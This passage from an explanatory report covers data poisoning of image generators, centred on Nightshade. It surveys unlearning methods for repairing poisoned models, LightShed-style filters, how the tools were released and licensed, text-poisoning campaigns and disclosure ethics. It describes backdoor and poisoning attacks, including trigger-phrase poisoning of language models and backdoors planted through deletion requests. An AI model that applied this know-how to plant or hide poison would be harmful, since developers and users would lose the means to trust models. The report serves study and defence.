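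Artists can state their wishes in robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the pages automated programs should leave alone. Nightshade was supposed to be stronger, because ignoring it would damage the developer's model. Once a developer can easily detect and clean the poisoned pictures, respecting the artist's wishes becomes voluntary again. Nightshade still has an advantage over robots.txt because its mark is in the picture itself and stays there when somebody reposts the work on another site.

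## Removing the effect of poison from a trained model

Finding the poisoned images in a dataset doesn't repair a model that has already trained on them. Developers can try to remove the poison's effect by unlearning, which adjusts the model directly. Shan and colleagues considered this impractical for large image generators, but they didn't test it. Other researchers have tested it against several kinds of poison, mostly on small image classifiers. Their results depend on how much of the poison the developer has found and on what the poison taught the model.

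### Unlearning for privacy and for repair

Most unlearning methods were a response to privacy law. Under rules such as the European Union's GDPR, people can ask a company to delete their data, including its traces in a trained model. The company then knows exactly which examples to remove. Retraining from scratch on everything else removes their influence completely, so privacy researchers use it as the benchmark and look for methods that come close with less computation.

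A developer with a poisoned model seldom has a complete list of the bad examples. Goel and colleagues call the task in that case corrective unlearning. They write $S_m$ for all the manipulated training examples and $S_f$ for those the developer has found. The identified fraction is

$$\alpha=\frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}$$

An unlearning method $U$ takes the trained model, the training data and the found examples, and produces a corrected model $M_u$. Two accuracies measure how well it worked:

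$$\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}}(U,\alpha)=\Pr\left[M_u(x)=y\mid x\in D_m\right]$$

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{retain}}(U,\alpha)=\Pr\left[M_u(x)=y\mid x\notin D_m\right]$$

Here $x$ is a new input, $y$ is its correct label, and $D_m$ is the set of inputs on which the poison causes errors. A good method makes both accuracies high even when $\alpha$ is small. For an image generator whose concept of "dog" was poisoned, the first accuracy would be the share of correct pictures for prompts about dogs, puppies and wolves. The second would be the share for all other prompts, such as those about boats or kitchens.

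Retraining is not the gold standard when the developer has missed some of the poison ($\alpha$ below 1), because the new model learns from what was missed. A method that perfectly imitates retraining with less compute will fail in the same way.

The developer therefore has to infer the effect of the undetected poison from the examples they have found. They could train a detector on those examples and search for the rest. LightShed does something similar, but with an unlimited supply of Nightshade images. Goel and colleagues point to results in learning theory suggesting that finding the rest this way may be impossible when the examples are few and the manipulation is well hidden.

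The two tasks also have different goals. Some privacy methods push a model towards random answers on the deleted examples. That may satisfy a person who wants their data forgotten, but a developer repairing a model's concept of "dog" needs the model to draw dogs.

### Dampening the weights that hold the poison

Goel and colleagues compared retraining with four cheaper methods, at values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1:

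- Catastrophic Forgetting continues training the model on the data that remains after the found examples are gone.
- Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the found examples and its old self on the rest.
- SCRUB alternates between pushing the model away from its old answers on the found examples and training it on the rest.
- Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter most to the found examples, without any further training.

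The earlier finding that 80% was not enough for retraining comes from the white-patch backdoor test, in which 500 of the 50,000 pictures were poisoned. When the labels were swapped instead, retraining helped steadily more as $\alpha$ rose.

SSD did much better on the backdoor. It first estimates each weight's importance to a set of pictures, based on how sensitive the model's error on those pictures is to that weight. It does this once for the found poison and once for the training data as a whole, then changes each weight $\theta_i$ as follows:

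$$\theta_i\leftarrow\begin{cases}\min\left(\lambda\,\dfrac{I_i}{I_{f,i}},\,1\right)\theta_i & \text{if } I_{f,i}>\tau I_i\\[2ex]\theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In this formula, $I_{f,i}$ is the weight's importance to the poison that was found, and $I_i$ is its importance to the training data. The threshold $\tau$ determines which weights change, and $\lambda$ determines how much they shrink. With $\lambda$ set to 1, a weight that is 100 times as important to the poison as to the training data shrinks to a hundredth of its size.

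SSD restored the model's accuracy on pictures with the patch even when only 10% of the poisoned pictures, or 50, had been found. The missed ones made up less than 1% of the remaining data, so they hardly affected the average importance. SSD also doesn't train on that data, so the missed pictures couldn't reintroduce the backdoor.

However, the repair also lowered accuracy on unaffected pictures, by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 3.3 points on CIFAR100, a similar collection with 100 classes. SSD didn't help with swapped labels.

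Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to where the damage is in the model. In the model with the backdoor, a few weights were up to about 800 times as important to the poison as to the other data. In the model trained on swapped labels, this ratio stayed below 200 for every weight. A backdoor adds a link between a patch and a label, which a few weights can store, but confusion between cats and dogs seems to be spread over many weights, including some that the model needs to recognize either animal.

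This is discouraging for repairing models poisoned with Nightshade, because a corrupted concept is more like a confused label than a backdoor. Nightshade has no trigger, and its effect spreads from "dog" to "puppy" and "wolf", which suggests that the damage is in weights these words share. Dampening those weights might make the model worse at drawing all three. A researcher could check this with fairly little compute by calculating the same importance ratios for a poisoned image generator.

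Goel and colleagues also tested SCRUB on medical scans with only two possible labels. It removed the backdoor even when little of the poisoned data had been identified, because a model trained away from the wrong label could only choose the right one. An image generator can draw a dog wrong in many ways, so training it not to draw cats when asked for dogs won't necessarily make it draw dogs.

### Newer methods for partly known poison

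In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) tried to make SSD less destructive. They suspected that SSD does most of its damage when it wrongly estimates that a weight has almost no importance to the training data. SSD divides by this estimate, so the ratio becomes huge and SSD shrinks a weight that the model needs. Their version uses an importance measure with fewer extreme values.

*Potion* also addresses how strongly to dampen the weights when nobody knows how much poison is left. It uses the poison already found as a stand-in for the rest, and increases the dampening until the model stops giving the found examples their false labels, with an extra margin for the examples that haven't been found.

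The researchers poisoned between 0.2% and 2% of the training data and varied how many of the poisoned pictures had been found, from one to all of them. Their method corrected 93.7% of the poisoned cases, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining. It reduced accuracy by 1.4% on average, compared with 5.7% for SSD. They also tested it on larger pictures and a transformer-based classifier. All of these tests involved triggers, so they don't show whether the method works on confused labels, where SSD failed.

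Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, take a different approach with a method called RELOAD. They designed it for companies that want to delete personal data immediately and unlearn it later. The company saves the gradient of the model's total error at the end of training. After deleting the data, it calculates the gradient for what remains and subtracts:

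$$\nabla L(D_{\text{forget}})=\nabla L(D)-\nabla L(D_{\text{retain}})$$

RELOAD calculates the gradient for deleted examples that a company no longer has. It uses this gradient to take one step that increases the model's error on those examples, resets the weights most closely tied to them, and trains the model on the remaining data until it recovers.

In a corrective test on CIFAR10 with 100 poisoned pictures, RELOAD restored high accuracy on the affected inputs when only 10 of those pictures had been found. Its last stage trains on the other 90, which could have brought the poison's effect back, but 90 pictures may have been too few. On CIFAR100, Bad Teacher did better than RELOAD but needed much more computation. Bad Teacher had done poorly in the tests by Goel and colleagues, so the ranking of these methods may depend on the set-up.

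RELOAD would be hard to apply to a large image generator. If 300 of the 600 million training images were poisoned, the developer would have to recover a tiny difference between two enormous sums. A diffusion model's training error also depends on the random noise added to each picture, so unless the developer used the same noise both times, the randomness could easily hide that difference.

The success of a repair depends as much on the kind of corruption as on the share of it that has been found. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning tasks by the share of bad data found and by how regular that data is, from unrelated errors to examples with a shared concept. The paper reports that earlier methods fail predictably outside the combinations of share and regularity they were made for. REM adds new neurons to the model, redirects the corrupted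 data to them and then removes or deactivates them. It performed strongly across the whole range, but this result is again only for image classifiers. Nightshade's poison would be at the regular end, because the images for one target all teach the model the same false concept.

### Tracing poison from one bad result

A developer is more likely to notice a wrong output than a poisoned training image. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-Influence*, start from one misclassified test picture and work back to the training examples responsible. They build on influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. Existing versions often pointed to the wrong examples, so the researchers looked at how the estimates change when they alter the test picture:

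$$\Delta\text{Infl}(i,j)=\text{Infl}\left(z_i,\,g_j(z_{\text{test}})\right)-\text{Infl}\left(z_i,\,z_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is a training example, $z_{\text{test}}$ is the misclassified picture paired with the model's answer, and $g_j$ replaces that answer with a random label and blurs, rotates or recolors the picture. These changes break the link between the test picture and the poison, so the influence of the poisoned examples drops sharply. The influence of clean examples shows no consistent change. The method repeats the test with many alterations and flags the training examples whose influence falls nearly every time.

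The researchers then retrained the model without the flagged pictures. They tried three attacks: the white patch from BadNets; the frequency trigger, a faint pattern spread over the whole picture; and Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen test picture.

| Attack | Dataset | Share of poison found | Share of flagged pictures that were poison |
|---|---|---:|---:|
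| White patch | CIFAR10 | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| White patch | CIFAR100 | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| Frequency trigger | CIFAR10 | 100% | 13.3% |
| Frequency trigger | CIFAR100 | 100% | 2.9% |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR10 | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR100 | 62.4% | 2.1% |

The method brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases, while the next best methods did so in three. Most of the pictures it flagged were clean. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR10, it discarded about 3,300 clean pictures to remove 500 poisoned ones, though this hardly affected the model's accuracy.

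The Witches' Brew result on CIFAR10 shows a weakness of $\alpha$ as a measure. Removing the 19.4% of the poison that the method had found, along with the clean pictures it flagged, stopped the attack. When the researchers removed the other 80.6% instead, the attack still worked every time. A few poisoned pictures did almost all the damage, so it mattered more which ones the developer found than how many. With the frequency trigger, however, the developer had to find nearly all the poison.

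A method that starts from a wrong output would suit an image generator with a poisoned concept, because every cat drawn for "dog" is a starting point. In tests on larger pictures with the white patch, using ten wrong results instead of one raised the share of flagged pictures that were poison from 49% to 67%. However, Nightshade images are made to resemble each other, so there may be no small group of them that causes most of the damage. The method also has to estimate the influence of every training example, which is far more work for hundreds of millions of images than for 50,000.

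### When the developer has found all the poison

LightShed found almost every Nightshade image in its tests. For a developer with the training data and such a detector, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and retraining should work. Unlearning is then useful only if it gives a similar result for less money.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods, giving each the full list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. This is a generous limit, which would be about $60,000 for the first Stable Diffusion.

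None of the methods matched retraining across the different attacks. Witches' Brew survived to some degree in all eight cases, and so did poison in a language model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Most of the methods had looked successful on a standard privacy test of whether a model was trained on a particular example, so a developer who relied on that test would think the poison was gone.

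The researchers also used poison that lowers a classifier's accuracy on everything. They repaired this damage much more easily, by training the model further on the clean data.

| Poisoned pictures, out of 50,000 | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after further training |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 750 | 81.7% | 87.7% |
| 1,000 | 77.2% | 87.6% |
| 1,250 | 69.6% | 86.7% |

A model retrained without the poison reached 89.2%, so further training recovered between 80% and 87% of the loss. This fits the earlier evidence that ordinary clean images repair a whole-model failure better than they repair a single corrupted concept.

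Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the other poison is so persistent. Poisoned examples move a model's weights further than the same number of clean ones, so reversing the change takes more training than the budget allows. They also seem to move the weights in a direction that clean examples barely affect. The researchers found support for both ideas in simple linear models, where they could calculate the ideal repair exactly.

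The second reason may not apply to Nightshade. Witches' Brew targets a single test picture, and almost nothing in the clean training data is relevant to it. But when Nightshade poisons the concept "dog", clean pictures of dogs directly counteract the poison. The first reason probably applies, since Nightshade images are designed to cause large changes.

*Delta-Influence* reports a better result for further training. After the researchers removed the flagged pictures, training the model further on the rest eliminated the poison's effect about as well as retraining from scratch. Differences in how long and how fast the two groups trained their models could explain the conflicting results.

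In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) also assumed that the developer has found all the poison. They collected 23 methods, including retraining and several entries from an unlearning competition. They poisoned 5,000 of CIFAR10's 50,000 training pictures with a small patch, and most methods removed the backdoor without much loss of accuracy. Five did not, and one of those left a model that put every picture in the same class.

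Results were more mixed for false labels. With 2,500 false labels, the best methods included SCRUB and SalUn, which its developers designed for image generation as well as classification. With 5,000, a method that sets many weights to zero gave the best balance between removing the poison and keeping accuracy. Three of the competition entries reduced the effect of false labels but left the backdoor working. A developer would therefore need to know roughly what kind of poison is in the model before choosing a method.

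### Unlearning with a weak filter

Few tools can find an unfamiliar poison as reliably as LightShed finds Nightshade images. The general-purpose filters that Shan and colleagues tried found at most 47% of the poisoned images, which gives an $\alpha$ of 0.47. In the backdoor test by Goel and colleagues, retraining was useless at that level, while SSD worked with an $\alpha$ of only 0.1. These results alone don't establish that SSD can work with a weak filter.

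$\alpha$ does not measure false alarms, and Goel and colleagues assume that every example in the found set is poison. But in an update with 100,000 clean images and 300 poisoned ones, only about 1.4% of the images the filter flags would be poisoned.

That would probably ruin SSD's estimates. Suppose a weight matters only to the poison. In a found set containing only poison, it would be more than 300 times as important as in the update as a whole. In the filter's set, it would be only about five times as important, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. *Delta-Influence* found that when the flagged set contained many clean pictures, SSD and SCRUB removed the poison but made the model much less accurate. Retraining and further training worked much better.

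Goel and colleagues also assume that the poisoned examples already found are a random sample of all the poisoned examples. A developer could get such a sample by carefully inspecting a random part of the dataset. If the developer instead filters for images with high training error, the poisoned images the filter misses may differ in kind from those it catches.

A poisoner can also offset a filter by posting more images. If the filter catches 47% of them, posting 1.9 times as many leaves the same number in the training data as if there were no filter. The share of poison images that a developer has to find therefore rises with the size of the attack. To leave no more than 25, the developer must find about 92% of them in an attack of 300 images and 97.5% in an attack of 1,000.

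### Concept editing in image generators

Most research on changing what a trained image generator can draw has been on concept erasure, which tries to stop a model from producing something its developer doesn't want, such as nudity or a living artist's style, rather than to remove the effect of poison. According to *eval-unlearn* (2026), a system for comparing concept erasure methods, some fine-tune the denoising network or the text encoder, while others calculate new weights directly or intervene while the model is generating a picture. It lists SSD among the fine-tuning methods, so people have already adapted that technique from classifiers to image generators.

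Its nine measures cover how completely the concept is gone, whether a clever prompt can bring it back, and how well the model draws everything else. None of them requires the model to draw the right thing in place of the erased concept. If a poisoned model draws cats when asked for dogs, erasing "dog" gets rid of those cats, but the model still can't draw a dog. Erasing "cat" would be worse, since it would damage a concept that still works.

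To repair the model, a developer has to edit it to replace the false meaning with the true one. The developer could try to make "dog" produce what the model draws for a phrase that still works. Such a phrase is hard to find because bleed-through also damages the closest substitutes, such as "puppy". Alternatively, the developer could weaken the false association and then train the model on clean pictures of dogs, much as RELOAD resets weights before retraining.

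Erasure research also suggests that a repair might not work every time. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) found that a model may still draw an erased concept when it starts from certain random noise, even with an ordinary prompt. Unlearning uses relatively few training steps, so it covers only a small part of the possible starting noise, and adding more steps can lower the quality of other pictures. A repaired model that draws ten good dogs might still draw a cat on the eleventh try, so the developer should test each prompt many times.

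*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes a way to erase a concept by training on pairs of images instead of relying on prompts, which makes it harder to recover the concept with clever prompts. The same kind of training might help repair a model that draws cats when asked for dogs. For each prompt about dogs, the developer could pair an image of a cat with an image of a dog and train the model to prefer the dog. The training can also affect unrelated concepts that look very similar, so a developer repairing "dog" would need to check "cat", "fox" and "wolf" too.

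A backdoor in an image generator should be easier to edit out once the developer knows the phrase that triggers it. The phrase has no legitimate meaning to restore, so the developer only has to make the model ignore it. Finding the phrase is the hard part, especially when an attacker has planted several.

None of these studies tried to remove Nightshade's poison from a text-to-image model, so the claim that such a model can't be repaired hasn't been tested against unlearning. The results from classifiers support Shan and colleagues' doubts about existing methods, since a confused concept is harder to fix than a trigger, and even a full list of the poisoned examples is often not enough to undo the damage. But these results don't settle the question for text-to-image models. Classifiers have no captions, and poison in them doesn't spread between related words. Most of the tests also restricted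 the developer to general methods that work without knowing what the poison does, whereas a developer whose model draws cats when asked for dogs knows what to correct.

The missing experiment would be affordable. A researcher could poison a public model such as SDXL with 300 Nightshade images, then try several repairs with 10%, 47% and all of the poison identified. They could then compare the results and cost of each repair with those of repeating the update. Until someone does this, artists can't count on the damage being permanent, and developers would be unwise to delete old checkpoints in the hope that unlearning will work.

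### Deletion requests as an attack

Offering unlearning gives attackers something new to exploit. *Hard to Forget*, by Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, studied certified unlearning, which guarantees that the changed model stays within a set distance of a retrained one. The system estimates its error after each deletion and retrains from scratch if the error gets too large. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that an attacker can plant training examples that produce an unusually large error when deleted. Requests to delete them then trigger retraining far more often than normal, and the developer loses the time and computation that unlearning was supposed to save.

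Forcing a developer to retrain could be as effective as corrupting a concept for someone who wants to make unlicensed training more expensive. But the attack depends on the automatic trigger for retraining, and heuristic methods such as SSD and SCRUB have no error guarantee that could activate it.

*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024), another survey, lists research on planting backdoors through unlearning. For example, an attacker could contribute poisoned pictures along with others that cancel their effect. The model would pass its tests, and the backdoor would start to work only after the developer deleted the second group at the attacker's request. A developer who grants deletion requests should therefore retest the model afterwards, even if it passed before.

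## Open source, free download and published method

The amount of poisoned data a developer has to deal with depends on how many people can make it. That depends on what a method's inventors release, which can be a paper, a free program, a hosted service or open source code.

### What each kind of release makes possible

Publishing only a paper is the most limited form of release. The Nightshade paper gives the formula for the perturbation, the limit on visible change and the way to choose captions. A programmer who knows diffusion models could write a working tool from it, and a model developer could do the same to test a filter, but an illustrator without programming skills could not use it.

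Even experts can do less with a description of a method than with its code. Other researchers told the Glaze Project, the Chicago group behind both tools, about noisy upscaling, the attack that strips perturbations from treated pictures. The group wrote its own version to test Glaze against. When the researchers later shared their code, the group found that it produced better-looking pictures than its own version had.

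A free program lets people who can't code use the method. Its makers give up control over how people use it, and VentureBeat pointed out that nothing technical stops someone from running Nightshade on AI-generated pictures or on other people's art. A rival toolmaker learns little from the program beyond what its output looks like, but that output is enough to build a filter like LightShed.

A hosted service keeps the program on its makers' servers, and users upload their pictures. WebGlaze is the hosted version of Glaze. According to the Glaze Project, it is invitation-only and free to any human artist who doesn't use generative AI tools, and research grants pay for the rented graphics processors. The operator can update the method for everyone at once and close an account that seems to be producing training pairs for a filter. But artists have to trust the operator with unprotected pictures,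 whereas the downloaded version of Glaze runs without a network and sends no art back. Controlling access to the service also does little good if anyone can download a program that uses the same method, as they can with Glaze.

Anyone can read open source code, change it and share the result. A programmer could adapt Nightshade to the image encoder of a newer generator, or build it into the upload page of an art site. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, says such licenses "may not discriminate against persons or groups" (Stack Overflow, 2022). Nightshade's makers therefore could not release it as open source and reserve it for artists, or exclude companies that want to build filters.

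### What the Chicago group released

In October 2023, three months before Nightshade came out, press reports such as Tom's Hardware's *Nightshade Data Poisoning Tool Could Help Artists Fight AI* said that it would be open source. Mindgard, a security company, still calls it an open-source tool in *Nightshade Data Poisoning*, a web page from 2025 or later. Some articles from 2026 add that other teams have built their own variants from the code.

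The program that artists use is not open source. The University of Chicago download page offers versions for Windows and for Macs with Apple chips, both under a software license, but no source code. VentureBeat reported at the launch that users must agree not to modify the underlying code or to "Reproduce, copy, distribute, resell or otherwise use the Software for any commercial purpose." The phrase "for any commercial purpose" may apply to the whole list, which would still let artists give each other free copies. Even then, the license forbids changing the program and using it commercially, both of which an open source license must allow.

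The group would have to deal with licensing restrictions before it could release the source code for all of Nightshade. Its download page links to non-commercial licenses for packages inside the program, and the group can't lift those restrictions on its own. It also used a commercial license for PyQt, a toolkit for building windows and buttons. The free version of PyQt requires anyone who distributes a program built with it to publish the program's source code.

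The group has given different reasons for not making the two tools open source. It says it made Glaze free "but not open source, so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", meaning attacks by people who know how the protection works. A few days after Nightshade's launch, Zhao told VentureBeat that the group would "likely do an open source version at some point" and that putting out different versions took more time.

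The group has since published some code, so the press reports are partly right. *nightshade release*, a public repository that gives Shawn Shan's address for questions, holds research code for making Nightshade images. The user collects more than 500 captioned pictures of a concept such as "dog", and the code picks the 100 best candidates and perturbs them towards a target such as "cat". The app, by contrast, selects the target automatically. The research code also caps the change to each pixel instead of the overall visible difference, which makes the results more stable but the changes easier to see.

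The repository's introduction describes the code as a basic reference version for experiments. It doesn't mention a license. Without one, people could read the code but would have no clear right to change and redistribute it. The app's source code still appears to be closed. The Glaze Project (2025) announced a new nonprofit, ETCH, in December, but there is no sign that this changed Nightshade's terms.

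### How far the closed program spread

Nightshade reached many people without being open source. It was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days, which overwhelmed the university's servers and forced the group to host copies elsewhere. Some users waited as long as eight hours for the file. Zhao told VentureBeat that he had expected extremely high enthusiasm but had still underestimated it.

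Most of the larger download totals are for Glaze. TRT World reported more than 1.6 million downloads of Glaze before Nightshade came out, and Zhao gave a figure of 2.2 million in January 2024. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* quotes him as saying that Glaze reached five million in 21 months, and puts the later total at almost seven million. A figure of nearly nine million for the two programs combined also circulates. Subtracting the later Glaze total from it would leave about two million for Nightshade, but the two totals may come from different dates.

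These figures also count downloads rather than artists. Glaze has had several versions since 2023, so someone who installed every update could be counted several times in its total.

### Would open code put more poison into training data?

Zhao argued for making the tool open source in October 2023, when the group still expected to release the code. According to press reports, he said the tool becomes more powerful as more people use it and make their own versions, because more poisoned images end up in training data.

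Few artists would use source code directly. Most would need a program with buttons, which the Chicago group has already made. That app has to download about 4 GB of extra files, and the Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide* warns that on a computer without a suitable graphics card, a 20-minute job can take five hours if other large programs are running. Open code could spare artists this work by letting an art site treat every picture on upload, though the site wouldn't need open source if the group gave it a license.

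A treated picture then has to get into somebody's training data. VentureBeat noted that treating a picture that developers have already collected makes no difference unless they collect it again for a later model. The caption matters too, and the user guide advises artists to describe each picture with a single term and put that term in the alt-text or near the picture. LAION-5B's developers would have thrown out a picture whose alt-text was only "dog", because they removed any image whose alt-text had fewer than five characters.

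By a rough calculation, only a small fraction of treated pictures would end up in a training dataset as poison for any one concept. If one in ten of the first 250,000 downloads led to ten treated pictures online, there would be 250,000 such pictures. LAION's developers kept about 12% of the captioned images they started with, and at that rate about 29,000 of the treated pictures would get into a similar dataset. If 2% of those showed dragons, the dataset would contain about 585 poison images for "dragon". The earlier estimate was that corrupting "dragon" in a base model trained on 600 million images would take about 12,500.

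On these assumptions, the poisoners would need about 5.3 million downloads, roughly 21 times as many. Glaze has passed that number with closed code. For a company that updates a model on 100,000 pictures from art sites, the original 585 could be more than enough, provided that at least 100 of them were in its batch. The assumptions are guesses, but they suggest that Nightshade's effect depends less on whether its code is open than on whether artists post the pictures they treat, how they caption them and where developers look for pictures.

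### When people make their own versions

The other half of Zhao's argument is about variety, which can weaken the attack. According to the user guide, Nightshade works best when it makes the same change to all images of a concept, so that every car, for example, looks like a cow to a model. This is why the app asks the user what the picture shows and then picks the false concept itself. If it picks the same one for everyone, thousands of strangers can train a model to make the same mistake without contacting each other.

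People with the source code can pick their own targets, and they may well pick different ones. Suppose each poison image pushes a model by one unit, as in the earlier example. If 300 images all turn cars into cows, they push the model 300 units in one direction. If 100 turn cars into cows, 100 into boats and 100 into hats, and the three directions are unrelated, the combined push is $100\sqrt{3}$, or about 173 units. Splitting the targets would probably weaken the poison less than this in practice, because all three groups still teach the model that "car" doesn't mean a car, and a poisoner who wants to deter scraping may not care what the model draws instead.

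Different treatments applied to the same picture can also interfere with each other. According to the guide, even Glaze and Nightshade, which the same people wrote, "step on each other's toes a bit".

A programmer who changes Nightshade also has no easy way to tell whether the new version works. The perturbation is hard to see whether or not it harms a model, so the only reliable test is to train one on the altered images. The repository advises against using DreamBooth or LoRA code, the popular low-compute options, for this test because they are meant for small-scale fine-tuning. Some people would skip the test, and artists could end up relying on variants that do nothing.

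Varying the pattern helps more against filters, but only if the new pattern is very different from the old ones. Martin and colleagues take LightShed's success against several families of tools as a sign that existing tools use only a small, structured part of the possible perturbations. Changing a few settings in Nightshade would probably produce perturbations within that same part. Someone able to invent a new kind of perturbation could work from the published paper and wouldn't need the app's source code.

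Open code would also help filter builders, who could produce training pairs faster than with an app made for individual artists and see how each new version differs from the last. But LightShed's builders succeeded without open code, and keeping Glaze's code closed didn't prevent attacks. In slides for a 2023 security conference, the Glaze Project already listed attempts to bypass Glaze "in the wild", and noisy upscaling defeated version 1.1 the following year.

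If releasing the code would have little effect on filters or on how many people use the tool, the better argument for releasing it may be maintenance. The group last updated the Nightshade app in April 2024. With the full source, other people could keep the app working and adapt it to target the encoders in current generators. A programmer can already try to adapt the research code this way, but artists would still need a program they can use.

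### Tools for voices, photographs and code

Researchers have built similar tools for other media, and the best form of release depends partly on whom each tool is meant to stop. AntiFake, from Washington University in St. Louis, adds inaudible noise to speech recordings that is meant to prevent an AI system from copying the voice. TRT World calls it freely available, but that phrase would also fit the Nightshade app, so it doesn't tell us whether anyone may read and change AntiFake's source. Silverer, from Monash University and the Australian Federal Police, lets people alter personal photographs before posting them on social media, to make them harder to turn into deepfakes.

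Like Glaze, both tools protect one person against someone who wants to imitate that person in particular. An attacker with a copy of the tool can apply it to their own material and practice removing the protection until something works. A free download is almost as useful for this as the source code. A hosted service that checks its users would make practice harder, which is a reason to prefer one for these tools if the makers can pay for the servers.

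CoProtector uses poison to protect public code repositories, such as those on GitHub, against companies that train models on them. An open source license can't exclude groups of users, so developers can't use one to keep AI companies out, and some may turn to poison instead. Poison is harder to hide in code than in a picture, because anyone can read the code and it still has to work for the people who run it.

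Kudurru, from the startup Spawning, doesn't alter the artist's files. It detects attempts to scrape images in bulk from a website, and the artist can then block the scraper or send it pictures that don't match the request. TRT World reported that more than a thousand websites had joined its network. A service like this can grow without publishing any code, because it grows by adding websites. Its weakness is that mismatched pictures are ordinary mislabelled data, and a caption filter caught most such data in tests by Shan and colleagues.

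### Campaigns to poison text on the web

Poisoning text requires no special software. Anyone who can publish a web page can join the "poison AI" movement that TechRadar described in August 2026, for example by posting made-up facts or jokes presented as true.

When many people each invent their own falsehoods to poison a language model, the poison is probably weak for the effort involved. The falsehoods teach the model unrelated things, and on any common subject they compete with a huge amount of accurate text. The finding that 250 documents can poison a language model is little help to these people, because all of those documents used the same rare trigger phrase. A campaign that agreed on one obscure phrase might succeed, but ordinary users of the chatbot would never notice.

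Unlike a Nightshade picture, false text also harms people directly. Visitors to an artist's page still see a dog in a treated picture of a dog, but a page of invented medical advice misleads its readers even if no developer ever trains on it. A chatbot that searches the web can also repeat the advice, and deleting the page from a training set doesn't prevent that.

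## Whether and how to publish a poisoning tool

The Nightshade group published its method in October 2023, released a closed-source program three months later and has since put research code online. Researchers who found ways to defeat Glaze and Nightshade then had to decide how to publish their attacks. Both groups have borrowed answers from software security, where people who find flaws have argued for decades about whom to warn, how long to wait and how much to reveal.

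### Rules from computer security

Many security researchers follow coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, then publish the details once the fix is out or a deadline has passed. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) describes giving OpenAI 90 days to fix a flaw that let him extract training data from ChatGPT. Supporters of full disclosure would publish everything immediately, arguing that publicity forces slow companies to act and lets users protect themselves in the meantime.

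Security engineers also try not to rely on a secret design. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. Designs tend to leak, and outsiders test secret designs less.

Researchers often publish a method but withhold its most dangerous part. In *Categorizing Service Worker Attacks and Mitigations* (2021), a study of attacks on web browsers, the researchers reported one attack to browser makers in April 2021. As far as they knew, nobody had fixed it by the time they finished the paper, so they left it out of their public code. In *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware that evolves to avoid detection, the researchers released their whole detection system but withheld the working malware. They are also preparing a version of the malware generator without the parts needed for a real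 attack.

USENIX (2024) introduced new ethics guidelines for its 2025 security conference, where the LightShed paper appeared. It also asked authors to make their results public or explain why they couldn't, and gave them an extra page to discuss ethics and the sharing of their results. The Nightshade paper appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Reviewers there credited Shan and colleagues with identifying an "impactful vulnerability", and none of the three reasons they published for accepting the paper concerns the release of the app.

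Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that software flaws may be a poor model for AI research in general. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers because companies can patch it, but Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming the same of AI. They argued that the effect of publication depends on whether good countermeasures are possible and whether attackers would have discovered the method anyway.

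### Flaws that nobody can patch

Carlini sorts flaws by how easily someone can fix them. Once a website's owner fixes a bug, nobody can exploit it again, so it makes sense to wait for the fix before publishing. But if someone broke a widely used encryption method, replacing it wouldn't protect the encrypted files that people had already posted. Carlini would publish that flaw quickly, because more people would trust the broken method each day he waited. He has handled his own discoveries in different ways.

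| Flaw | Could anyone fix it? | What Carlini did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT could leak its training data | Yes, OpenAI could change the service | Gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing |
| Expired web domains let an attacker poison image datasets | Yes, the datasets' owners could add integrity checks | Told the owners, who added the checks before he published |
| A university website let an attacker change students' enrollment | In principle, but the people who built it had left | Kept quiet for four years |
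| Copyists can remove Glaze's perturbation | Not for pictures already online | Sent Glaze's developers a draft but did not wait for a fix |

The enrollment website is the exception. Although nobody was left who could fix it, Carlini said nothing because students had to use the system and no other university was likely to adopt it. Whether the people at risk can act on a warning seems to matter most, and is a better test than whether a patch exists.

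By that test, developers of image generators should hear about a poisoning method early. They can keep their old checkpoints, set aside pictures downloaded after the tool's release and start building a filter. But they can't change how few training pictures most concepts have, and nobody can recall a poisoned picture once other people have copied it. If researchers had to hold back their code until someone fixed the flaw, they would be holding it back indefinitely.

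Another problem is that coordinated disclosure is meant to spare the owner of the flawed system any harm, while Nightshade's developers want companies that train on unlicensed art to face a cost. A warning that spared every company would defeat the tool's purpose.

It is also unclear what "publish a defense with the attack" would mean here, because people disagree about which is which, as they don't with malware. Artists use Nightshade to defend their work, but OpenAI has called such use "abuse", according to 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"*. A detector released with Nightshade would help some developers exclude artists' pictures from training and help others clean the pictures to train on them.

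### The warning to four companies

Shan and colleagues write in the 2024 version of their paper that Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI all knew about Nightshade before publication, but don't give a date. They report the app's first 250,000 downloads in the same passage, so "publication" may mean the May 2024 conference paper, which came out four months after the app.

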